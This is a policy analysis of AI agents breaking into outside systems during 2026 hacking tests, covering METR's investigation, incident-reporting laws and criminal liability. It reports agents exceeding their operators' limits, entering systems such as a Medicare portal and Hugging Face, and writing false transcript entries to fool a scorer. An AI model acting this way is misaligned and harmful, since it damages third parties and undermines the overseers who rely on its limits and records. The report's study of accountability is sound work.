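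The review deserves considerable trust on the agents' behaviour, because the investigators had the raw evidence and corrected the first explanation of the motive. But the critic has the stronger case on accountability, because nobody from outside could ask who had approved the restart on July 7. To its credit, METR also discloses that while drafting and editing, it considered that its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its decisions. It stands by its conclusions, but any investigator who needs an invitation to the next case will always have this worry.

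### What METR wants from companies

METR had called for more the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to keep systematic records of cases in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions. It also wants independent researchers to lead the investigation of the worst cases, or at least review it in depth. The researchers would try to determine whether particular training runs had produced the behaviour and whether the company's planned remedy would work.

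The table compares the access that METR asked for with what it got from OpenAI and what Anthropic has promised for its four breaches.

| METR's request | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Run the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model | Not public |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, nearly all from one week | Wide access, including other periods |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers | Yes, and staff may share confidential information |
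| Search the training data | No; training was out of scope | Not public |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days | Eight weeks, which both can agree to extend |

METR already had a basis for its request in the 44 incidents it had published in May, from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR (2026) rates each incident on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its limits and how much it did to avoid detection. These scales help compare agents, but neither measures what the people in charge knew or did, so the list is much more useful for studying misalignment than for establishing accountability.

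METR had published no findings on Anthropic's four breaches by early December. It has published two other reviews of the company, and their terms show how much independence can vary even between the same two organisations. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied entirely on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing, and METR expects different terms in future.

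The second followed an 11-week investigation of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this work was separate from METR's inquiry into the breaches. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to keep it from competitors. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and disclose the cuts. That is a useful safeguard, because readers at least know what kind of evidence they can't check. But if a company made similar cuts to a report on a breach, the affected party might learn that someone had made a mistake but not see the proof.

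### An accident board for AI agents

The critic of OpenAI's terms wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board, with a law to compel companies that refused. The board doesn't need an airline's invitation to investigate a crash, and it can demand evidence. Airlines and manufacturers may contribute experts, but the board reaches its own conclusions about the probable cause. It doesn't decide who is legally liable, and US law keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, so engineers have less to fear from answering its questions.

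A board like this would be especially useful when several companies are involved. Irregular's tests led models from four developers into real companies' systems, and each developer investigated mainly its own part. A board could have asked Irregular and Anthropic what each understood about the internet connection and published both answers.

A board can read evidence without publishing it, so it could handle the trade secrets that companies would object to sharing in their transcripts, as it can with aircraft makers' secrets. The number of incidents is a more serious difficulty. OpenAI alone had notified more than 100 organisations by October, and METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. A board would have to choose the worst cases without relying on the companies' severity ratings. For the other incidents, the October practices from NIST and the security agencies suggest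 that companies use independent external auditors, but that advice is voluntary.

An air-accident board can also count on finding a flight recorder, because regulators require airliners to carry one. No comparable recorder existed in the haulier's case. Even an investigator with every legal power could not have obtained the transcript, because the software firm deleted it on day 35 and the investigator would have arrived after day 77.

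## What must be reported, to whom and how soon?

An investigation can begin only once somebody reports the breach. OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach by August 11 and told Services Australia on September 10. The month's delay probably didn't break any reporting rules. Several laws and codes give companies between one and 15 days to report serious incidents, but most did not cover this case, and none required OpenAI to tell Services Australia.

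### The rules in December 2026

In the table, a general-purpose model is one that can do many kinds of tasks, as the models behind ChatGPT can. Under the two state laws, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

| Rule and status | Who reports, and to whom | What counts | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI; applies since August 2025 | Developers that signed it, to the EU's AI Office and sometimes national authorities | Serious cybersecurity breach; serious harm; death; lasting disruption of critical infrastructure | 5 days for a breach, 15 for serious harm, 10 for a death, 2 for infrastructure | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |
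| EU AI Act, Article 73; postponed to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to national authorities or the AI Office | The same harms, but not breaches as such | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for infrastructure | Becoming aware of the incident |
| California's SB 53; in force since January 1, 2026 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | "Critical safety incidents", defined below | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Discovering the incident |
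| New York's RAISE Act; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Large developers of frontier models, to a new state office | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | Determining that an incident has occurred |
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law; in force | The organisation in charge of the personal data, to its data protection authority | Loss, change or exposure of personal data, unless the risk to people is low | 72 hours | Becoming aware of the breach |
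| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive; applies through national laws | Organisations in important sectors such as energy and health, to a national cybersecurity body | Incidents that seriously disrupt their services or harm others | 24 hours for a warning, 72 for a fuller notice, a month for a final report | Becoming aware of the incident |

### Europe: a five-day deadline with unclear limits

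The EU code comes closest to covering an agent's break-in. Developers sign it voluntarily, mainly to show that they comply with Article 55 of the AI Act, and OpenAI is a full signatory, according to The Next Web. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". This summer's amendments postponed other parts of the Act but did not change these duties, according to The National Law Review.

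Under the code, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion of involvement is enough. The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model's part in them, and the company's response. The analysis of causes can come later, and the developer records anything it doesn't yet know. It then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

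However, the code doesn't define a "serious" breach. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting among the questions that the code leaves open. The code takes its definition of a serious incident from the Act. That definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights, but it doesn't list breaches themselves. A developer could therefore argue that a breach with none of these consequences isn't a serious incident, even though the code sets a deadline for reporting breaches.

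OpenAI had filed a serious incident report by early September. Hennis (2026) says in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Act may not have required the report, while Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. On November 24, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the European Commission, which runs the AI Office, had since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents.

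The largest uncertainty is whether incidents involving unreleased models must be reported. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. But the code applies to serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", and its definition of a model includes versions with few or no safeguards. A few of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on the market, so the code very probably covered them. If all the agents had used the unreleased research model, OpenAI would have had a much better argument for not reporting, although the damage to Hugging Face would have been the same.

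Article 73 will add little for such cases once it applies. It covers high-risk AI systems, meaning those with listed uses such as hiring, credit and critical infrastructure, or those built into regulated products such as medical devices, and a hacking test fits neither category. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that, under the amendments, the AI Office will have sole charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and will receive serious incident reports. That should at least keep the reports from being split among 27 national authorities.

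### California and New York: thresholds set at catastrophe

California's law covers internal models more clearly than Europe's rules do. SB 53 applies to frontier models whether or not the developer has released them, and large developers must regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using these models internally.

The threshold for reporting an incident is very high, though. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the law defines this as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The July attack on Hugging Face was far below the reporting threshold.

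The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it, and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Some of the agents in the July attack put false entries in their transcripts to fool the automated scorer. ExploitGym tested hacking rather than deception, so the exception for tests might not apply. But OpenAI could reply that cheating a scorer doesn't materially raise catastrophic risk, and the law provides no standard for deciding whether it does.

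New York copied much of California's approach but shortened the reporting deadline to 72 hours. It uses the same kind of threshold, so the shorter deadline makes no difference for breaches that injure nobody.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the European code. OpenAI applies the framework's risk assessments to released models, but to internal models only "in some cases", when the risk comes from a model getting round oversight. OpenAI also promises to meet the legal deadlines but doesn't list them.

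### Ordinary breach rules put the duty on the victim

The GDPR and NIS2 require the organisation that suffered the breach to report it, although their shorter deadlines and much lower thresholds would seem to suit a break-in by an agent well.

Suppose the haulier in the invented case is in Europe and its delivery records contain customers' names and addresses. Because it is in charge of that personal data, the GDPR would require it to report the breach to its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. It became aware on day 126, when the lawyers' letter arrived, so its deadline would be day 129. The software firm had known what had happened since day 91, but the GDPR would not have required it to warn the haulier. The GDPR places that duty on firms that handle data on another organisation's behalf, and the software firm had never worked for the haulier.

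The law is written for intrusions by criminals, who are unlikely to report what they did. The operator of a runaway agent is usually a company that can be contacted, has a legal department and has good reason to cooperate. It may also be the only party that knows the breach happened.

A newer European law comes a little closer. Since September 11, 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices to report flaws that attackers are exploiting in their products. They must send a warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 to the EU's cybersecurity agency and a national response team, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). They must also inform affected users. If this requirement had applied in July, JFrog might have had to report the flaw in its package store within a day of hearing about it from OpenAI. This is uncertain because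 the law defines an exploited flaw as one used by a "malicious actor", and a court would have to decide whether an agent trying to pass a test is one.

### Would any rule have covered the Medicare breach or the wiki?

| Rule | Medicare portal | DSEwiki |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Doubtful: the model was unreleased, and the agent took nothing sensitive | Doubtful: agents misused a site that anyone could edit, and caused no known serious harm |
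| AI Act, Article 73 | No: not yet in force, and not a high-risk system | No, for the same reasons |
| SB 53 | Very unlikely: nobody was hurt | Very unlikely, although the agents did get round OpenAI's limits |
| RAISE Act | No: not yet in force | No: not yet in force |
| GDPR and NIS2 | No: an Australian agency, no personal data, and no duty on OpenAI | No: no known exposure of personal data, and no duty on OpenAI |

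The EU code is the only rule here that OpenAI might plausibly have broken by waiting until September. If the code applied to the Medicare breach and OpenAI became aware of its model's involvement on August 11, it had five days, until August 16, to report a serious cybersecurity breach, or 15 days, until August 26, to report serious harm to property or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations. The email to Services Australia on September 10 came 25 days after the first deadline and 15 days after the second.

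Even a report on August 16 would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels. The code doesn't require OpenAI to tell the organisation whose systems its agent entered, so Services Australia could have stayed uninformed while OpenAI met every deadline. The AI Office could have told the Australian government, but the code doesn't require that either. This is the easiest weakness to repair, because a duty to tell affected parties would fit in one sentence and has precedents. The GDPR already requires organisations to tell people about a breach that puts them at high risk, and the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to tell their users.

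The wiki case is harder to fit into any of these laws. The agents had ignored OpenAI's limits for weeks, which other developers and regulators would want to know about, but what they did to the site was closer to vandalism. A harm threshold low enough to cover a case like this would also cover ordinary spam, so the law would have to make the agent's behaviour reportable in itself.

### When does a company become aware?

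All these deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, so none would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI found the Medicare breach. A company that reviews its agents' runs will also have more to report than one that never does. The EU code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to track serious incidents, check sources such as media reports and incident databases, and give outsiders a way to report. But OpenAI found the Medicare breach in its own stored runs, months before any journalist could have written about it.

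Companies can also disagree with regulators about what awareness means. Under the Commission's guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer is aware once an initial assessment gives it "a reasonable degree of certainty". If OpenAI had reached that point only after two weeks of checking, on August 25, its deadlines under the AI code would have been August 30 and September 9, so a notice on September 10 would still have been late. For that notice to meet the five-day deadline, OpenAI would have to show that it first became aware on September 5 or later, more than three weeks after its own security team recorded the case.

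It is also unclear whose knowledge counts. In early July, the people leading OpenAI's response to the package store did not know about the message board that colleagues had found on June 27. If a company counts as aware only when its leaders are, poor internal communication delays the deadline. It would be better to start the clock when any employee whose job includes handling incidents learns of the breach. This would give leaders a strong reason to make sure warnings reach them.

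A regulator could close much of the remaining gap by also setting a deadline for the search. If operators had been required to review every run with internet access within 14 days, OpenAI would have had to check the Medicare run by July 2. With a five-day limit on reporting, it would then have had to report by July 7, the day it restarted the ExploitGym tests. At OpenAI's scale, AI models would have to do most of the reviewing and would make some errors, so the rule might have to begin with agents that lack their normal safeguards.

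### OpenAI's voluntary framework

On September 16, twelve days after Reuters reported on the wiki, OpenAI published its own rules for disclosing misalignment. OpenAI had said nothing about the wiki because it did not consider the incident a security breach. The new rules apply whether or not an incident was a breach, so they cover the kind of case that the laws miss.

Any OpenAI employee can flag a suspected case. Investigators then assess what happened, what they still don't know, whether it affected anyone outside the company, and whether to disclose it, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. The Indian Express reports that senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether a case needs further investigation. Employees who want to disclose a case but are overruled can take it to senior leadership (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses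 six new AI safety incidents*).

OpenAI assigns each case to one of three tracks.

| Track | Kind of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further work | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex, and generally involving third parties | None |

According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, a published report covers what happened, any harm, how OpenAI discovered the behaviour, and what it will do next. OpenAI can publish before it has fixed the problem. Before September, by its own account, it often waited until it could combine several cases in one report. One of the first six reports includes an example from October 2025, eleven months earlier, so even the 12-day target is a large improvement.

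But the framework has no deadline for the cases that matter most to outsiders. Counted from August 11, its targets would have been August 19 and August 27, but the Medicare breach involved a foreign government, so OpenAI would almost certainly have put it on the track with no target. On that track, OpenAI may issue an initial notice while it investigates but doesn't have to, and security, legal or responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face breach would have gone on this track too. In July, OpenAI announced its role in that breach one day after finding out, which is faster than the framework's fastest track.

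Taking longer over such cases is reasonable because the affected party may still have an open flaw and should hear about the breach before the public does. Those reasons also support a separate, shorter deadline for telling the affected party, but the framework's published targets cover only publication.

OpenAI also keeps the final decision on whether to publish. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) points out that the company can still conceal cases because the framework is voluntary. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that the company acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into the RubyGems software repository, only after others had made them public. The right to escalate may help an employee whose manager is too cautious. If Reuters' sources are right, it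 would have helped less in the wiki case, because they describe resistance from several parts of the company and say that officials already knew.

OpenAI could make the framework much easier to check by publishing the number of cases employees flag each quarter, the number on each track and the age of the oldest case still open. These figures would not reveal a flaw or name a victim, and readers could see whether cases were accumulating on the track with no deadline.

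### Other laboratories and common standards

Anthropic, Google and Meta are not known to have published a comparable timetable. The Indian Express notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have also reported incidents months after they happened. Anthropic has the better record on notifying affected organisations, since it wrote to them within three days of confirming that its models had breached their systems. Google decided that the Gemini breaches didn't require public disclosure. A framework like OpenAI's would at least have allowed employees to challenge that decision.

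OpenAI wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators, and is working on a way to report incidents to the US government. Kai Chen, who leads its alignment research, told Axios that the company was acting voluntarily because no industry-wide framework had explicit disclosure standards. That is true of misalignment in general, but the European code covers serious breaches, and The Next Web points out that OpenAI had already signed it.

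The practices that NIST and two US security agencies published in October could provide a common trigger for reporting. Under them, an agent can cause a "control incident" by breaking its operator's limits, even if nobody is hurt. The wiki incident would qualify, because the agents broke OpenAI's read-only limit. The Medicare incident is less certain, because the limits that the agent clearly broke were the portal's rather than its operator's. A common standard would therefore also need to cover entry into another organisation's system, whether or not the operator had forbidden it.

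It would also have to deal with incidents that involve several companies. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (2026), Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz object that the Commission's draft guidelines for Article 73 assume one system causes one event. Their example is pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to one another and pushed prices up without any explicit agreement. Similarly, each developer whose model entered the same small company during Irregular's tests could have judged its own case too minor to report. The EU code lets a developer combine similar incidents in one report, but only a regulator that collects reports from all the developers could notice that they share a contractor.

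### Tell people quickly, or check first?

The affected party benefits most from a prompt report, because it can then close the flaw, look for other intruders and save its logs before they expire. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission warns that evidence of what led to an incident is often scattered and easily lost by the time a company learns of it. In the invented case, the haulier's logs might still have existed on day 91 but not on day 126.

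Prompt public disclosure also helps other companies. OpenAI's announcement on July 21 set off the searches that uncovered the breaches in Irregular's tests. If OpenAI had waited a month to publish, Irregular's customers might have kept running the same tests.

Companies that want to check before they report also have a reasonable case, because early explanations are often wrong. Hugging Face's first guess about the agents' motive was wrong, and so was Anthropic's July verdict on its own breaches. False alarms also waste time. If OpenAI had rushed its 100 or so notices and got one in five wrong, about 20 security teams would have spent days looking for nonexistent intruders.

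Publishing details of a flaw before it is fixed can also help attackers. OpenAI's *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy* sets no strict timetable for publishing flaws that OpenAI finds in other organisations' software. It allows OpenAI to publish without the vendor's permission when there is credible evidence that someone is exploiting the flaw, or when publication is essential to protect others. After an agent's break-in, the usual reasons for delaying publication are weaker because the operator's agent has already exploited the flaw.

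Lawyers may worry that an early report will look like an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission, but act legal doubts whether that principle will hold in practice. A company can reduce the risk by reporting what the agent did and leaving out the cause until it knows it.

Most of the arguments for checking first concern what a company tells the public. They are much weaker against a private message to the affected party, in which the operator can say that it suspects a breach and is still investigating. A sensible rule would set a separate deadline for each audience: 72 hours for the affected party, five days for a regulator and 30 days for the public, with an extension if the flaw is still open. Counting from August 11, the deadlines for the Medicare breach would have been August 14, August 16 and September 10, which was the day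 OpenAI first wrote to Services Australia.

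## Is an agent's break-in a crime, and whose?

An AI agent's break-in may be a crime, since most countries punish unauthorised access to computers. Johnson's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) quotes Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, on the Hugging Face breach. Ohm told a US Senate hearing that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports, they would read like an indictment that contained a confession.

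US courts generally hold a company criminally liable when an employee commits a crime at work at least partly for the company's benefit, and they attribute the employee's guilty mind to the company. An AI agent has no guilty mind to attribute. The law treats an AI system as software or property, as Krook explains. In 2023, an English judge found that a chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason Jaswant Singh Chail had set out to kill the Queen, but did not decide whether the chatbot was culpable.

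None of this protects a person who tells an agent to break into a company, because the agent is then just that person's tool. The breaches of 2026 are harder cases because no evidence has emerged that anyone at the companies wanted them.

### What a prosecutor has to prove

A prosecutor usually has to show that a person accessed a computer without permission and with a guilty state of mind. The table lists the state of mind required for the main offences in the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the UK Computer Misuse Act 1990 and Australia's Criminal Code.

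| Offence | Conduct | Mental element |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA, section 1030(a)(2) | Entering a computer without permission and obtaining information | "intentionally accesses" |
| CFAA, section 1030(a)(5)(B) | Entering a computer without permission and damaging it | "intentionally accesses" and "recklessly causes damage" |
| Computer Misuse Act, section 1 | Making a computer perform any function | "with intent to secure access", and "knows" that the access is unauthorised |
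| Computer Misuse Act, section 3 | An unauthorised act in relation to a computer | Knows that the act is unauthorised, and intends to impair a computer or is reckless about it |
| Criminal Code, section 478.1 | Causing unauthorised access to restricted data | "intends to cause the access or modification", and "knows" that it is unauthorised |
| Criminal Code, section 477.2 | Causing unauthorised modification of data | "knows the modification is unauthorised", and is reckless about impairing the data |

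Under the Australian code, people cause unauthorised access if their conduct "substantially contributes to it". An employee who starts an agent's run probably meets this conduct requirement.

Permission is a simple question in Hugging Face's case but a harder one in others. Australia's access offence covers only "restricted data", meaning data behind an access control system. The Medicare portal was open to the public, but it refused some of the agent's requests before the agent reached non-public files. A prosecutor could argue that those refusals were an access control, and a defence lawyer could reply that a faulty public form does not count as one. The agent also modified data by leaving a small test file on the server, but the file apparently impaired nothing, so section 477.2 would be hard to use. DSEwiki let anyone edit its pages, so even a human spammer might have had a defence, at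 least until the moderator began deleting the posts.

Most cases would fail because prosecutors could not prove that the defendant had the required state of mind. US Justice Department policy tells prosecutors to be ready to prove that defendants knew, at the time, the facts that made their access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told Johnson that a CFAA charge would not be the way to pursue these hacks under current law. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, the Australian lawyer Blaine Hattie calls agents "a poor fit" for access offences because prosecutors must attribute intention or knowledge to whoever deployed the agent. The law firm Sparke Helmore, in *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access navigating privacy and cybersecurity risks*, expects the same difficulty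 and adds that collecting evidence across borders would be hard.

### Intent, recklessness and wilful blindness

Operators who run hacking tests come closest to criminal intent, because they want the agent to break into something. But OpenAI wanted its agents to attack the programs in ExploitGym, which it was entitled to attack, and that isn't the same as intending to enter Hugging Face. The bookkeeper in the invented case, who asked only for matched invoices, is even further from guilt.

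Recklessness roughly means knowingly taking an unjustifiable risk. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), a law firm's analysis, suggests that a company might be reckless if it told a highly capable model to exploit software flaws, switched off its safeguards and left it some connection to the internet. OpenAI's July tests fit this description fairly well. Under the CFAA, however, the recklessness concerns the damage, and the defendant must still have entered the computer intentionally.

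In both cases that Mondaq relies on, the defendant chose to access other people's systems and misjudged the effects. In 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and crashed many of them. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had meant the program to get into computers without permission, even though he had not meant to cause damage. The other case is a 2021 civil claim over a software update that Porsche sent to customers' cars, which caused damage Porsche did not intend. By contrast, nobody has shown that OpenAI and Anthropic chose the access when they decided to run the tests.

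The British and Australian offences have much the same limit. Recklessness about the impairment is enough, but the defendant must know that the act or modification is unauthorised.

Wilful blindness could fill part of this gap, since courts can treat people as knowing something that they took care not to find out. Under the test the US Supreme Court set out in a 2011 patent case, defendants must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The lack of chain-of-thought monitoring on ExploitGym helped to keep OpenAI ignorant, but it looks more like neglect than deliberate avoidance. A manager who told staff to stop reading transcripts because of what they might find would be far more likely to meet the test.

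### Can a company know what none of its staff knew?

Before the Hugging Face breach, different teams at OpenAI each knew some of the relevant facts. Countries differ on whether a court may combine what the teams knew.

In the United States, a company can sometimes be treated as knowing everything its employees know between them. In 1987, an appeals court upheld the conviction of the Bank of New England for failing to report large cash withdrawals. A customer had repeatedly presented several cheques at once, each for less than the $10,000 reporting limit but together worth more. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew. On that approach, OpenAI knew by July 7 about the message board, the movement through its network and the captured package store. But courts have been much more reluctant to find that a company intended something when no single employee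 did, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intent.

To convict a company of a crime that requires a guilty state of mind, English prosecutors have traditionally had to show that one very senior person, the company's "directing mind", had it. Parliament began extending this rule to senior managers in 2023, starting with economic crimes, but prosecutors must still find one such manager with that state of mind. If the warnings never reached the leaders of OpenAI's response, as the company maintains, this rule would protect the company because its internal communication was poor.

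Australia has the rule that best fits a case in which many people contributed to the break-in. Under section 12.3 of the Criminal Code, a court must attribute intention, knowledge or recklessness to a company that "expressly, tacitly or impliedly" authorised or permitted the offence. A prosecutor can prove authorisation or permission by showing that the company's culture "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to" the offence, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. Culture here includes an attitude, policy, rule or practice, even if it exists only in the part of the company where the activity took place. The prosecutor need not show that any individual had a guilty mind. Prosecutors have seldom used the rule, so it is uncertain how a court would apply it to an AI laboratory.

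The code also lists, in section 12.4, a failure to provide adequate systems for getting relevant information to the relevant people as evidence of corporate negligence. That closely describes what went wrong at OpenAI in early July, but negligence isn't enough to establish any of the computer offences above.

### Three states of knowledge

The table gives the likely prospects of a charge of unauthorised access against the operator.

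| What the operator knew | United States | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody foresaw a breach | None | None | None |
| Staff had ignored a warning | Very poor | Very poor | Arguable against the company |
| Breaches had happened, and it repeated the same set-up | Poor | Arguable | Best of the nine |

Anthropic's breach in January is the nearest example of a first breach that nobody foresaw. Anthropic should have checked the internet connection, but carelessness does not prove intention or knowledge, and a company can't have tolerated behaviour it had never seen. The bookkeeper's case is slightly worse for the developer, which had a report that its model sometimes used stray passwords, but that falls well short of knowing that the agent would sign in to the haulier's server.

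Californian prosecutors allege that OpenAI missed warnings before its agents attacked Hugging Face, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). If the person who approved the July 7 restart knew of all three warnings, that person probably took an unjustifiable risk. However, recklessness about the access is not enough to establish an access offence in any of the three countries.

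Under Australia's culture rule, a prosecutor could argue that the decision in June to let the run continue, and the restart, showed a practice of tolerating agents that got round their limits. OpenAI would answer that it wanted its limits respected, since it took the package store offline on July 5 and cancelled the agents' credentials. It could add that tolerating agents that break its own rules is different from tolerating break-ins at other companies.

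The Medicare breach, which Australian prosecutors would care about, happened earlier, on June 18. The only warning OpenAI's staff are publicly known to have had by then was the sighting in late May, so the case would be weak.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company whose agent broke into a system could say it hadn't known this was possible. Kajunju thinks that after a second, third or fourth incident, a company that lets it happen again acts at least knowingly.

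The argument gets stronger with every incident, but knowing that agents can break out is different from knowing that the next run will. The argument is also harder to make in the United States, where Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the CFAA's access offence in 1986, partly to spare people who access someone else's files by accident. It fits English and Australian law better. An English jury may infer intention if the defendant knew that a result was virtually certain, and under the Australian code people intend a result if they know it will occur "in the ordinary course of events".

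Over enough runs, an unsanctioned action by an agent can become nearly certain. In AISI's July test, agents took unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 of 122 runs. If AISI had repeated the test unchanged and each run had carried the same independent risk, the chance of at least one more such run would have exceeded 99.9%. The runs weren't fully independent, since some agents followed others' directions, and not every unsanctioned action was a break-in. AISI began the July test four days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face breach, but it had not yet seen its own agents attack outsiders. It was therefore closer to having ignored a warning than to having known that an attack was nearly certain.

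A court might still decline to infer intent from statistics. A large bus company can be almost certain that one of its drivers will injure somebody this decade, but nobody says it intends the injury. The company is excused because it trains its drivers and maintains its brakes. The argument from known breaches is therefore most persuasive against an operator that changes nothing after learning of them, and it weakens with each serious precaution the operator takes.

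When a company learned of an incident also matters more than when it happened. California says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 incidents, according to Infobae's *Arizona abrió una investigación penal contra OpenAI por agentes de IA* (2026). If OpenAI found most of these in its search after July, they are weak evidence of what it knew when it restarted the tests, but they would be good evidence of what it knew when it started any similar run in December.

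### What have the authorities done?

Only one authority is publicly known to have opened a criminal investigation. On November 18, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, announced an inquiry into OpenAI and other AI companies over the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents". NDTV's *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents* reports that Mayes wouldn't name the banks or the other companies, and was looking at whether violations of state law were continuing. Infobae notes that nobody has explained what the agents did inside the banks or whether they affected any customers. Arizona's computer tampering law makes it an offence to recklessly disrupt computer services, which might avoid some of the difficulty with intent. But Mayes has not said which law might apply, and the investigation may not lead to charges.

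Other American states have taken different routes. Fifteen Republican attorneys general told OpenAI in August to preserve its records, according to Mack's *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed the company and then sued it on November 16. Bonta argues that developers are legally responsible for preventing cyberattacks by their models during testing as well as after release, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. He also accuses OpenAI in the lawsuit of stonewalling state investigations, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026). The case is civil, so California doesn't have to prove a crime. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major laboratory has found.

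Federal prosecutors had filed no criminal charges by October 13, according to Mills's *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (2026). In June, before any of these breaches became public, President Trump ordered the attorney general to prioritize CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers illegally. The order does not change what prosecutors have to prove.

Australia came close to referring the breach to the police in September. Albanese said there would "obviously be legal consequences", and the government's task force was to consider whether an offence had occurred and whether to involve the police, ITPro reported. Marles thought the breach raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law. A briefing written for the responsible minister six days before the public announcement had found no regulatory implications, according to Information Age.

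By November, nobody had formally reported a crime, so the federal police had not investigated. HeadTopics writes that the agent broke no current law, but the Australian government has published no legal reasoning for that view. Information Age reported that Albanese did not answer directly when reporters asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it hadn't technically broken the law.

### Enforce the old laws or write new ones?

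Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge who studies existential risk, told Jose and Thomas that governments should first consider enforcing their existing laws against computer intrusion. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, made a similar argument in TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026): "We would prosecute humans who did such hacking." Walsh also wants company officers to face criminal liability, because AI companies are too rich for fines to hurt.

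Chiodo is right that the police should investigate, even if a conviction is unlikely. Police can compel evidence that METR could only request. They could find out who approved a run, what that person had read, and whether anyone had chosen not to look. Without those facts, no one can tell a blameless accident from wilful blindness. The Australian government could easily have reported the Medicare breach to the police. Even if no one had been charged, the reasons for that decision would have shown other companies where the legal limits are.

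There is a good case for a new offence to cover future breaches. The Australian review wants a "failure to prevent" offence explored, which would depend on whether a company took reasonable steps against harmful conduct by its model. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, compared the present excuse to claiming not to know that a gun was loaded. Australia already has such an offence for foreign bribery, and a company can defend itself by showing that it had adequate procedures. A similar offence for agents would focus the trial on what the company did about monitoring, containment and earlier warnings, rather than on what somebody intended. Most of the fault in 2026 lay in those three areas.

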